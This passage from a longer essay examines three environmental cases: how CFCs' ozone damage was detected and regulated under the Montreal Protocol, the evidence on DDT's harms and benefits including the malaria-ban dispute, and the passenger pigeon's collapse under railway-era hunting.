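Scientists could test parts of the theory without waiting for measurable ozone loss. Balloon measurements in 1975 showed that CFC concentrations fell with height in the stratosphere, as they should if ultraviolet light was breaking the compounds up. Researchers then found chlorine monoxide there. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences broadly supported Molina and Rowland and estimated that the ozone loss would eventually reach about 7 percent.

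Many American consumers had already stopped buying spray cans with CFCs. The manufacturer S. C. Johnson stopped using the gases in 1975, and federal agencies banned them from most spray cans at the end of 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The United States acted on a theory, about seven years before anyone reported a large loss of ozone. The ban was cheap because propane, butane and simple pumps could replace CFCs in most cans. It did not cover refrigerators, foams or solvents, and as those uses grew, world production was rising again by the early 1980s.

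The forecasts also became less alarming after 1979. Chemists kept revising their measurements of how fast the reactions ran, and the National Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss went from 7 percent in 1976 to 16.5 percent in 1979, then to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. By 1984, about a third of the ozone over one Antarctic station was disappearing each spring, but someone who followed only these reports would have concluded that the danger was smaller than Molina and Rowland had feared.

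### The ozone hole

The station was Halley Bay, where the British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone since 1957 with a Dobson spectrophotometer. The instrument compares sunlight at two wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it mostly lets through. The measurements are in Dobson units, 100 of which correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimeter thick at standard temperature and pressure (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration [NOAA], 2026).

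Until the early 1970s, the October average for ozone over Halley Bay, Antarctica, was around 300 Dobson units. It then fell to about 200 by 1984. Joseph Farman, who ran the measurements, suspected the aging instrument and sent a replacement, but the new one gave low readings as well. A British station farther north recorded a smaller decline. Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published the results in *Nature* on May 16, 1985, and blamed chlorine from CFCs. They were right about the chlorine, although the detailed chemistry they proposed was wrong.

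Shigeru Chubachi had already recorded unusually little ozone at the Japanese station Syowa in 1982 and presented his results at a conference in Greece in 1984. His data covered only a short period, and few people noticed.

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. According to Richard McPeters, a scientist on the NASA team, its software flagged readings below 180 units, which nobody had reliably reported before, but kept the data. His account contradicts a popular story that NASA missed the hole because the software threw away very low readings as errors. In 1984 the team noticed a large cluster of flagged readings from October 1983. They checked them against a ground station at the South Pole, which had mistakenly reported about 300 units, so the satellite seemed to be wrong. The team eventually decided that the satellite values were real and had submitted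 a conference paper about them when Farman's article appeared.

The satellite record supports McPeters. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* puts the lowest reading over Antarctica in 1979 at 194 units. The annual minimum stayed in the 190s for several years, then fell to 173 in 1982, 154 in 1983 and 124 in 1985. A threshold of 180 would have flagged very little before the spring of 1982, so the software cannot have hidden the hole for more than about two and a half years. The popular story is partly true, because the team's idea of a plausible reading made them slower to believe the data. But NASA's scientists had the data, and within months of the British paper they could show that the loss covered an area the size of a continent.

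### Why the models missed it

The Antarctic ozone hole was a second surprise. Molina and Rowland's cycle does most of its damage high in the stratosphere, at around 40 kilometers, and the models predicted a loss of a few percent over many decades. In the hole, ozone was disappearing much lower, at about 12 to 20 kilometers, where there are so few free oxygen atoms that the second reaction in the cycle is very slow. Modelers also assumed that nearly all the chlorine at that height was held in reservoir compounds, which do not destroy ozone.

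In 1986 Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist at NOAA, and several colleagues including Rowland proposed that clouds were releasing it. During the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air over the continent. The trapped air gets so cold, below about −78°C, that thin clouds form even in the very dry stratosphere. On the surface of the cloud particles the two reservoirs react with each other:

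HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air. The nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, which removes the nitrogen that would otherwise turn active chlorine back into a reservoir. When the sun returns at the end of winter, its light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, and these attack ozone through a cycle that needs no free oxygen atoms:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂ (twice)

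ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

Together these reactions turn two molecules of ozone into three of ordinary oxygen. In the middle step, two molecules of chlorine monoxide react with each other, so doubling the amount of chlorine monoxide makes that step about four times as fast. This helps explain why ozone loss grew so abruptly while atmospheric chlorine rose fairly steadily. Bromine from other industrial chemicals adds to the damage. The Arctic loses less ozone because its vortex is usually warmer and breaks up earlier.

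In 1986 Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica that found evidence of unusual chlorine chemistry. Some meteorologists still thought that changing winds might be moving the ozone elsewhere. The strongest evidence came the next year, when a NASA research plane flew from Chile into the ozone hole and found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide rose sharply.

The models did not include reactions on cloud surfaces because chemists did not think they mattered much in the stratosphere. So even after scientists had a correct theory of which product was dangerous, the forecasts were badly wrong about where and how soon the worst damage would occur, and how severe it would be.

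### From Vienna to Montreal

Governments had begun negotiating over ozone in the early 1980s through the United Nations Environment Programme. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted other countries to restrict spray cans as they had. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its producers little because they had spare capacity. Neither side gave way, and the Vienna Convention, adopted on March 22, 1985, required no cuts. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* describes the convention as a framework for cooperation on research, observation and scientific assessment.

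Farman's paper appeared eight weeks after the Vienna Convention, so the ozone hole cannot have been the reason for it. The delegates in Vienna also passed a resolution calling for further talks on a binding protocol, with 1987 as the target. The process that led to the Montreal Protocol therefore had a timetable before the public had heard of the hole.

The hole's influence on the Montreal Protocol is harder to judge. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately left it out of their discussions because scientists had not established its cause. They relied on models of gradual global ozone loss. In April 1987 researchers ran several of these models on the same assumptions about future CFC use, and the results agreed well enough to undermine the argument that the science was too uncertain. Countries adopted the Protocol on September 16, 1987,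 the same day as one of the NASA plane's most revealing flights. NASA announced its findings two weeks later.

The hole probably still made some difference. Satellite images of it appeared in newspapers and on television, and they probably made it harder for a government to openly block a treaty. The negotiators also had other reasons to act. American environmentalists had sued the EPA to make it regulate CFCs, and Congress was considering trade restrictions against countries that did not regulate them. American companies preferred rules that also applied to their foreign competitors.

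The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrialized countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries with low consumption had ten more years. Members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. The Protocol also required regular scientific reviews, and members could tighten the cuts on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty.

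A 50 percent cut would not have closed the hole, because chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising. The hole had a clearer effect on the decisions that followed. In March 1988 an international panel that NASA had organized concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic loss. It also reported that ozone over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969. In London in 1990, members agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and to set up a fund that pays for the transition in developing countries. In 1992 they moved the date for industrialized countries forward to 1996. Every country has since ratified the Protocol, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency.

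### Producers and substitutes

DuPont had looked for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s and found several that would work. They cost several times as much, so nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. The company cut back the research around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In September 1986 an American industry group to which DuPont belonged announced it would accept international limits on the growth of CFCs. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the rules created a market for them.

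Some European officials suspected that DuPont already had the substitutes and wanted a treaty so that it could sell them. The timing does not really support this. In early March 1988, after the Protocol, DuPont's chairman still told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On March 24, nine days after the NASA panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. This more or less kept the promise it had made in 1975, although it had waited 13 years for the evidence.

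Several features of the industry made CFCs easier to phase out. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the world's supply, and they had the expertise to make the replacements. CFCs accounted for only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. They were also less entrenched than they seemed. Electronics companies had considered one CFC essential for cleaning circuit boards, but once they had to look for alternatives, many switched to water-based cleaners or changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

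The first major substitutes for CFCs in refrigeration and foams were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). Unlike CFCs, they were made with hydrogen, so that hydroxyl could destroy most of the gas before it reached the stratosphere. HCFCs still carry some chlorine into the stratosphere, and the Protocol later restricted them too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes them as very powerful greenhouse gases. Some also break down into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), a persistent substance.

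Chemists knew that HFCs trapped heat when companies adopted them, so the harm to the climate was foreseeable. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the treaty through the Kigali Amendment. The amendment commits countries to an 80 percent cut in HFC consumption by 2047, according to KT Press's *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). NOAA reports an estimate that compliance will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, not counting emissions of one potent gas, HFC-23.

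### The state of the ozone layer in 2026

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. It has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, a NOAA scientist explained in IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025). The decline is slow partly because old building insulation and landfills are still leaking CFCs.

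The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to recovery. In 2025 the hole averaged about 7.2 million square miles at the height of the season, the fifth smallest since 1992. The total mass of missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 the hole averaged 9.6 million square miles, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring.

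Weather explains most of the difference. Atmospheric waves that normally disturb the polar vortex were weak in August and September 2026, so the cold air covered a larger area. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine levels were still as high as in 2000. The change in weather from one year to the next therefore affected the hole's size more than a quarter century of declining chlorine did.

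The hole was also shallower than some earlier ones. Ozone above the South Pole fell to 105 Dobson units in October 2026, compared with a record low of 92 in October 2006, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026). Comparing many years gives better evidence of recovery. NASA describes a 2018 satellite study that found 20 percent less ozone depletion during the Antarctic winter in 2016 than in 2005.

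The international scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 on average across the rest of the world. NASA now projects the 2070s for the Antarctic. The next full assessment, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, is due at the end of 2026.

These dates assume that countries keep to the treaty and that its exemptions do little harm, and there is reason to doubt both. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen after 2012, although production was supposed to have ended. Air measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, where foam makers had apparently started using the gas again. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

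The other problem is the Protocol's legal exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products such as plastics. As Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent of these chemicals would escape and that this use would decline. Instead, feedstock use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

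Reimann and colleagues estimate that, at current rates, these leaks will delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. Without the leaks, recovery would come in about 2066, much later than the 2040 given in the 2022 assessment. The two estimates presumably define recovery differently, so the length of the delay is more useful than the date.

Finding both problems required measurements of the air, because official production figures had not revealed them. Large parts of the world, especially in the global South, still have few monitoring stations. When the members of the Protocol met in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed building more but could not agree on how the host countries would operate them.

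## Harm from a product that also saved lives: DDT

DDT harmed birds of prey indirectly. A farmer sprayed cotton, the insecticide passed through several other animals, and a falcon that had never been near the field laid eggs that broke in the nest. The cause of such a harm is hard to find because there are several steps between the product and the victim. If the product also has a large benefit, people have a good reason to keep using it even after someone finds the cause.

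### Typhus, malaria and cotton

Chemists first made DDT in 1874, but nobody knew it killed insects until the Swiss chemist Paul Müller tested it in 1939. It was cheap and long-lasting, and people could handle it without obvious ill effects. According to *The importance of vector control*, its first major success came at the end of the Second World War, when the Allies used it against body lice to stop a typhus epidemic in Europe.

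DDT's greatest benefit was against malaria. The mosquitoes that carry the disease often rest on indoor walls, where insecticide can kill them. The older insecticide, pyrethrum, had to be sprayed every week, according to *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011). DDT had to be sprayed only once or twice a year, so governments could protect remote villages. In 1955 the World Health Organization (WHO) began a campaign to eradicate malaria, mainly by spraying houses. Brazil's cases fell from 6 million to 37,000, according to *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy*.

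In 1970 the US National Academy of Sciences wrote that DDT had prevented 500 million malaria deaths in little more than two decades. This is the best-known estimate of the lives DDT saved, and it is almost certainly far too high. It implies that DDT prevented more than 20 million deaths a year, while the WHO put actual malaria deaths at about 5 million a year around 1960, according to the blog Millard Fillmore's Bathtub. Without DDT, malaria would have had to kill about 25 million people a year, far more than it killed before DDT existed.

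In 1953 the entomologist Edward Knipling gave a more believable figure of 5 million lives saved in DDT's first decade of use. He had led some of the research that brought DDT into use, so he was not a neutral judge.

Rajiv Bahl and Anup Anvikar (2026), writing in the Malayalam newspaper *Metro Vaartha*, put India's malaria toll at about 75 million cases and 800,000 deaths a year around independence in 1947. By 1965 there were about 100,000 cases and no reported deaths. If DDT caused most of this decline, it probably saved several million lives in India alone. But the drug chloroquine also helped, and some deaths may have gone unreported. A worldwide total in the tens of millions seems plausible, but nobody has good data on what would have happened without DDT.

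Farmers, meanwhile, were spreading large amounts of DDT outdoors. The EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) puts total American use over 30 years at about 1.35 billion pounds, with annual use peaking at nearly 80 million pounds in 1959. By the early 1970s, more than 80 percent of the DDT still used in the United States went on cotton.

### How DDT builds up in a food chain

DDT is useful on walls because it persists, but outdoors that persistence makes it a stock pollutant, meaning one that builds up over time. It can stay in soil for decades. It also evaporates and travels on eroding soil. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, noted in *Consolidated DDT Hearings* (1972) that scientists had found it in whales far from any sprayed field.

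DDT hardly dissolves in water but dissolves easily in fat. When a bird eats fish, it burns or excretes most of the food, but much of the DDT stays in its fat. DDT therefore becomes more concentrated at each step up the food chain, a process called biomagnification.

The concentration in the bird climbs until the bird loses as much DDT each day as it takes in. Suppose it absorbs a share *a* of the DDT in its food, eats a fraction *f* of its own weight each day, and gets rid of a fraction *k* of its stored DDT each day. The two flows balance when:

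concentration in bird ÷ concentration in fish = *a* × *f* ÷ *k*

For example, a bird that eats a fifth of its weight in fish each day, absorbs 80 percent of the DDT in them and loses 1 percent of its stored DDT a day will end up with 16 times the concentration found in the fish. If it lost 20 percent a day, its concentration would be lower than theirs. Biomagnification therefore depends mostly on how slowly an animal loses the substance.

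In 1967 George Woodwell, Charles Wurster and Peter Isaacson published measurements of DDT in a salt marsh on Long Island, New York, where a local commission had sprayed it to control mosquitoes for about 20 years. The figures below are in parts per million and include DDT's breakdown products.

| Sample | Concentration | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.00005 | |
| Plankton | 0.04 | 800 |
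| Silverside, a small fish | 0.23 | 6 |
| Tern | 3.91 | 17 |

In the largest jump, from water to plankton, the plankton mostly absorb DDT directly from the water rather than eat it. The highest reading was about 75 parts per million in a ring-billed gull, 1.5 million times the concentration in the water. Gulls travel widely and eat garbage, so that bird may have picked up some DDT elsewhere. But the general pattern was clear, and the researchers noted that the highest levels approached those in animals dying of DDT poisoning.

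Wurster wrote in 1969 that DDT and related insecticides were probably more widely distributed than any other synthetic chemicals. However, someone who tested only the water would have found almost none of them.

### Thin eggshells

The body turns DDT into DDE, which lasts even longer. Most birds of prey that carried DDE did not die of it, but many could no longer raise young.

While trying to explain why peregrine falcons were disappearing, the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe kept finding broken eggs in their nests, according to Patuxent Research Notes' *DDE and birds of prey*. He suspected that the shells were thin. To test this, he needed eggs from before DDT, much as Clair Patterson had needed old ice to find the natural level of lead. Hobbyists had been saving such eggs in their collections for decades.

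Collectors empty an egg through a tiny hole, so Ratcliffe could not measure the shell's thickness without breaking it. He instead used an index, which according to the blog Birds Outside My Window is the shell's weight in milligrams divided by the product of its length and breadth in millimeters. If two eggs are the same size, the lighter shell is thinner.

Ratcliffe (1967), in *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey*, reported that the eggshells of British peregrines had abruptly become thinner in the late 1940s. His longer paper, *Changes attributable to pesticides in egg breakage frequency and eggshell thickness* (1970), reported that the eggshell index had fallen by 19.1 percent for peregrines, 17.2 percent for sparrowhawks and 9.9 percent for golden eagles. For peregrines and sparrowhawks, the change began in 1946–47, just as DDT came into general use.

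Hickey and Anderson (1968), in *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds*, found the same thing in the United States. The eggshells of three species of birds of prey in steep decline had thinned by 19 percent or more, starting in 1947. The date alone is weak evidence that DDT was the cause, because many other things changed after the war. But they also compared herring gull eggs from five states and found that eggs with more residues of DDT and related compounds had thinner shells.

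Feeding experiments directly tested whether DDE thinned eggshells. In 1969 Robert Heath and colleagues reported that mallards fed DDE laid eggs with shells up to 13 percent thinner, and that more of the eggs cracked. A year later Stanley Wiemeyer and Richard Porter found that DDE thinned the shells of captive kestrels, which are small falcons, by 10 percent. Biologists later gave captive kestrels different doses and found that higher doses produced thinner shells. The relationship between the DDE in an egg and the thickness of its shell was the same as in wild kestrels.

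The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) denies that DDT thins eggshells at all. Chickens and quail are barely sensitive to DDE, which forms when DDT breaks down, so experiments on them can make DDE look harmless. The experiments on ducks and falcons are much better evidence of its effect on falcons.

Researchers took longer to work out how DDE thins eggshells. A bird's shell gland builds the shell from calcium and carbonate. Around 1970, researchers proposed that DDE blocks an enzyme that helps supply the carbonate. Later work on ducks pointed instead to prostaglandins, signaling molecules that help move both ingredients into the shell.

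Thin shells do not explain the whole decline in every country. Many British ornithologists blame the crash in Britain's peregrine numbers mainly on dieldrin and aldrin, insecticides more poisonous than DDT that came into use in the 1950s and killed adult birds. But those insecticides cannot explain why shells had become thinner several years before they came into use. In North America, DDE was probably the main cause of the decline.

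Some of the damage to wildlife reversed after spraying ended. *Organochlorine pesticide and polychlorinated biphenyl residues in selected fauna* (1977) covers a New Jersey marsh where the county stopped using DDT after 1966. Between 1967 and 1973, average residues fell by 84 to 99 percent in nine species, although nearly all the samples still contained DDE.

The birds recovered more slowly. The lower 48 states had fewer than 500 pairs of bald eagles in 1963, according to *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar* from the Environmental Defense Fund, which brought the first lawsuits against DDT. The US Fish and Wildlife Service estimated about 71,000 nesting pairs in 2019. Peregrines had stopped breeding in the eastern United States by the mid-1960s, and biologists released thousands of captive-bred birds to restore them. The end of DDT was probably necessary for both recoveries,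 but stronger protection from shooting also helped.

### Warnings before *Silent Spring*

Scientists worried about DDT before farmers had used much of it. In 1945 chemists at the US Food and Drug Administration reported that DDT built up in the fat of dogs and passed into their milk. The same year the British entomologist Vincent Wigglesworth warned in the *Atlantic Monthly* that it could upset the balance of nature by killing useful insects along with pests. In 1946 Clarence Cottam and Elmer Higgins of the Fish and Wildlife Service described tests in which heavy spraying killed fish and birds, and urged people to use the smallest dose that worked.

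In 1945 Rachel Carson, a biologist at the same agency, offered *Reader's Digest* an article on the agency's DDT tests, but the magazine turned it down. Her book *Silent Spring* (1962) made pesticides a national issue. She described robins dying after they ate earthworms from under sprayed elm trees, and grebes dying at a California lake after the authorities treated the water with a close relative of DDT. Carson wanted people to use far less insecticide, though she did not call for an end to all of it. One of her reasons was that heavy use would breed resistant insects and leave doctors unable to use insecticides against malaria.

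These early warnings set DDT apart from CFCs, but the thinning of eggshells was latent. It began in about 1947 and nobody reported it until 1967, a detection lag of 20 years. The response lag in the United States was about five years. If the warnings of 1945 and 1946 count as good evidence, however, there was almost no detection lag, and the response lag was more than 25 years.

### The American decision of 1972

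Between 1963 and 1969, four government committees recommended phasing out DDT. By the time Ruckelshaus made his decision, American use had fallen about 85 percent from its peak because insects had become resistant, better products had appeared, and public concern and restrictions had grown. American farms therefore depended on DDT much less than they had in the 1950s.

The EPA held a hearing on DDT with 125 expert witnesses. In April 1972 the hearing examiner recommended keeping all the "essential" uses. He accepted that DDT could harm wildlife, but concluded that the particular uses in dispute did not. On June 14 EPA administrator William Ruckelshaus overruled him and canceled nearly all uses on crops.

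He weighed DDT's risks against its benefits. DDT spread beyond anyone's control and built up in food chains, so no instructions on a label could make it safe. For most crops, farmers had substitutes that broke down faster. The evidence on cancer came from mice, and he called the risk to people "remote and unquantifiable", but he thought that risk was still a reason to demand a real public benefit in return. He saw too little benefit in using DDT on cotton, since growers in some regions were already managing with much less of it.

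The defenders of DDT had one very good argument, which was the danger of its chief substitute, methyl parathion. That chemical broke down quickly but was far more poisonous to the people who sprayed it, and it had killed untrained workers. Ruckelshaus therefore delayed the order until the end of the year so that officials could train farmers. Even so, part of the risk moved from wildlife to farm workers, at least for a time.

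The order left public health officials free to use DDT, and it did not apply to exports. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 1973.

### Evidence on human health

Few people have died of DDT poisoning, and in studies, workers and volunteers who took in large amounts showed little sign of illness. Ruckelshaus pointed out that those studies were too short to detect cancer. Almost everyone carried some DDT, which left no good comparison group. Americans had an average of nearly 8 parts per million in their body fat in 1971, according to EPA's *New DDT Report Confirms Data Supporting 1972 Ban, Finds Situation Improving* (1975).

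In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans. It found sufficient evidence that DDT causes cancer in animals and limited evidence that it does so in people. The human evidence was strongest for liver cancer, testicular cancer and non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

A woman's risk of breast cancer from DDT may depend heavily on when she was exposed. Most studies that measured DDT or DDE in adult women found no clear link. The epidemiologist Barbara Cohn and her colleagues instead tested blood stored in California since the 1960s. In 2007 they reported that, among women who had been under 14 when DDT came into use, those with the most DDT in their blood had about five times the risk of breast cancer by age 50. In 2015 they found nearly four times the risk in daughters whose mothers had the most of one form of DDT in their blood during pregnancy.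 Each study included only about a hundred cases, so the true effects could be much smaller.

People in sprayed houses have the highest exposures today. *DDT* (Van den Berg, Amwele and colleagues, 2025) cites a WHO assessment that found exposures above levels of potential concern in some areas, particularly for unborn children, breastfed infants and the workers who do the spraying. These risks are still hard to quantify, but they are probably smaller than the risk of leaving a house unsprayed where malaria is common and DDT is the best available protection.

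### The Stockholm exemption

The Stockholm Convention, a treaty against long-lasting pollutants that took effect in 2004, bans DDT on farms but allows it against insects that carry disease. A country may use it when it has no safe, effective and affordable alternative, but must join a public register and report every three years.

The Stockholm Convention's *Acceptable Purposes* lists 13 countries still on the DDT register and eight that have withdrawn. Most of the 13 no longer spray DDT. Van den Berg and colleagues report that its use for disease control fell from 6,170 metric tons in 2008 to 369 in 2023, when only India, South Africa and Zimbabwe were still using it. India planned to stop using DDT in 2025 but to keep making it for export.

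Cost is the main obstacle to ending the use of DDT. The newest insecticides for house spraying cost 2.2 to 4.3 times as much, but labor and transport make up most of the expense of spraying, so switching would raise the cost of protecting each person by about 16 to 24 percent.

### Did a ban on DDT kill millions?

Some of DDT's defenders say that environmentalists caused millions of deaths from malaria. They argue that DDT was close to defeating malaria when Carson's book led to a ban, and that the disease then came back. ACSH puts the toll at a million deaths a year, mostly in Africa.

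There has never been a worldwide ban on using DDT against malaria. The American order exempted public health uses, and so does the Stockholm Convention. The order also can't explain why the WHO gave up on eradicating malaria in the near term, since the WHO did so in 1969, three years earlier.

The campaign had other problems. Mosquitoes in Greece were resistant to DDT by 1951. The United States, which had provided more than 85 percent of a special WHO fund for the campaign, stopped contributing in 1963. According to *Malaria eradication in Mexico*, the campaign also left out most of sub-Saharan Africa, where about 90 percent of the world's malaria cases and deaths occurred. A ban on DDT therefore could not have ended an eradication program there.

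Both sides of the DDT debate often cite Sri Lanka. Its malaria cases fell from millions after World War II to 29 in 1964, and it stopped spraying because it seemed to have beaten the disease. Half a million people then caught malaria in 1968–69. Nájera and colleagues blame a surveillance system that failed to react to four years of worsening figures. The country went back to DDT, but it became less effective as mosquitoes grew resistant, and Sri Lanka switched to another insecticide in the mid-1970s, according to an article in the British magazine Prospect. India was still using DDT when its cases climbed back to 6.4 million in 1976.

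Restrictions on farm use may even have helped against malaria. Spraying fields exposes far more mosquitoes to DDT than spraying the walls of houses does, so it breeds resistance faster. But house spraying also breeds resistance, so ending farm use could only have slowed it.

The defenders are right on the smaller point that DDT's reputation made it harder to get in some places. Prospect quotes Allan Schapira, a WHO official, saying donors sometimes insisted on another insecticide even where DDT was the best option. Botswana told the treaty secretariat that it gave up DDT in 1998 partly because it could not find any of good quality and partly because residents complained about stains on their walls.

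South Africa provides the best evidence that giving up DDT could lead to deaths. It switched to pyrethroid insecticides in 1996. Mosquitoes resistant to pyrethroids then spread, and malaria cases rose to more than 60,000 in 2000. The government brought DDT back that year, and cases fell steeply, although it also introduced a better malaria drug in 2001. Even in this case, South Africa recorded 458 malaria deaths in 2000, far fewer than millions. Defending the claim of millions would require identifying many countries that wanted DDT, had mosquitoes it could still kill, and could not get it because of environmental pressure.

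## Sudden collapse of an abundant species: the passenger pigeon

Bald eagles in the lower 48 states fell to fewer than 500 pairs but recovered after farmers stopped using DDT. There were probably many more passenger pigeons than that in the early 1890s, when dealers were still selling plenty of them, yet the species never recovered. The last confirmed wild bird was shot in 1902, and the last captive one died in 1914.

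In a threshold collapse, a population falls below the size it needs to recover and keeps shrinking even if the original pressure stops. In slow depletion, people remove animals faster than they breed, and the population grows back when people stop. The two can look the same for decades. If there is a threshold, the damage can become permanent while it still looks modest. This is the main reason to compare the pigeon with AI, apart from the reading in which humans take the pigeon's place.

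### How many pigeons there were

The usual estimate of 3 to 5 billion passenger pigeons comes from a 1955 book by A. W. Schorger. Nobody ever surveyed the species, and writers disagree about which date the estimate refers to. Some accounts apply it to the 1800s. *A message from Martha* (2014) applies it to the time of European colonization and suggests that the true number may have been as high as 10 billion.

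The historical evidence consists mostly of travelers' descriptions of flocks. Around 1810 the ornithologist Alexander Wilson watched a flock in Kentucky that he estimated to be a mile wide and 240 miles long, judging the length from the birds' speed and the hours they took to pass. He assumed three birds per square yard, which gave about 2.2 billion birds. John James Audubon later assumed two per square yard for a somewhat shorter flock and got 1.1 billion. Neither man could measure the density, and any error in it changes the total by the same proportion.

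One independent check comes from *Drastic population fluctuations explain the rapid extinction of the passenger pigeon* (Hung, Shaner and colleagues, 2014), which estimated how many pigeons the acorns of eastern North America could feed, at 30 acorns per bird per day. A typical year's crop would support 1.1 to 1.6 billion birds, a very good one 6.7 to 8 billion, and a very bad one fewer than 200 million. The estimate is rough because it ignores beechnuts and other foods, but it makes a population in the billions believable.

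### Railways, telegraphs and professional hunters

Passenger pigeons bred in enormous colonies, which moved from year to year to wherever the trees had dropped the most nuts. Some nesting sites were three miles wide and thirty long, according to American Heritage. People had always hunted the birds there. Many Native Americans took only the young, because they feared that the adults would abandon the site if disturbed.

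Before the railways, a hunter who found a colony could kill far more birds than the people nearby could eat, and the rest had little value. Railways then let hunters sell the surplus in cities. In 1851 the town of Plattsburgh, New York, shipped an estimated 1.8 million pigeons, at 31 to 56 cents a dozen. The telegraph network spread in the 1860s and carried news of where the birds were nesting, so professional trappers could follow them all year. At least 600 people worked as pigeon trappers in 1874, and about 1,200 in 1881.

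Railways and telegraphs are general-purpose technologies, meaning people use them throughout the economy. Nobody built them to hunt pigeons, and someone assessing their dangers in the 1840s would probably not have considered harm to birds.

They also weakened a protection that most hunted animals have. When animals become scarce, hunters usually spend more time finding each one, until hunting no longer pays. But the pigeons still gathered in a few large colonies as their numbers fell. A trapper who learned of a colony by telegraph could fill his nets almost as quickly as before, and one large net could catch 3,500 birds at a time.

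By the mid-1870s, dead pigeons sold for less than the cost of the barrels and ice (Mongabay, *One of the most dramatic extinctions in recent times*, 2014). Low prices might have ended the hunt, but dealers switched to live birds, which they could hold in pens until prices rose. Many starved there. Shooting clubs also bought live pigeons as targets, and *Large-scale live capture of Passenger Pigeons Ectopistes migratorius for sporting purposes* (Hume, 2015) describes newspaper accounts of the professional trapping that supplied the clubs.

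### The last great nestings

The last very large nestings were in 1874 and 1878. At Petoskey, Michigan, in 1878, hunters reportedly killed 50,000 birds a day for nearly five months, or about seven million in total. When the surviving adults tried to nest again elsewhere, hunters killed them before they could raise any young. Mongabay quotes the biologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues, who wrote that one hunter shipped about three million birds from Michigan that year. Another account gives three million as a hunter's career total, which is more plausible.

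According to Ehrlich and colleagues, the passenger pigeon was gone from Michigan by 1889. Collectors took the last known wild nest and egg near Minneapolis in 1895.

A few birds survived in captivity in Milwaukee, Chicago and Cincinnati. The Chicago flock never had more than 19 birds, and few of its eggs hatched. According to Salem Press, the Cincinnati Zoo began offering $1,000 for another pair in 1899, but nobody claimed it. The zoo's last male died in 1910, and its last female, Martha, died on September 1, 1914.

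### Warnings and laws

Some people noticed the decline early. In 1838 the historian Caleb Atwater wrote that pigeons no longer nested in Ohio because people had settled too much of it. He was exaggerating, since a few large colonies survived there after 1850, according to The Birding Wire's *The Passenger Pigeon in Ohio* (2014). In 1856 the French writer Bénédict Henry Révoil predicted that within a century the only passenger pigeons left would be in museums.

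In 1857 a committee of the Ohio state senate reportedly rejected a bill to protect the passenger pigeon, calling the bird "wonderfully prolific". The source of this story is uncertain. Ohio History Connection's *Now for Number 5* (2010) attributes the story's best-known line, "The passenger pigeon needs no protection", to John Maynard Wheaton, a doctor and ornithologist who commented on the state's new game law in 1860. Wheaton may have been repeating the committee, or later writers may have confused the two.

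The committee's reported view was a reasonable guess for anyone who judged by the size of the flocks. Flock size is an especially misleading guide with a nomadic bird. If the pigeons stopped coming to one county, people there could suppose, often correctly, that they had gone to another.

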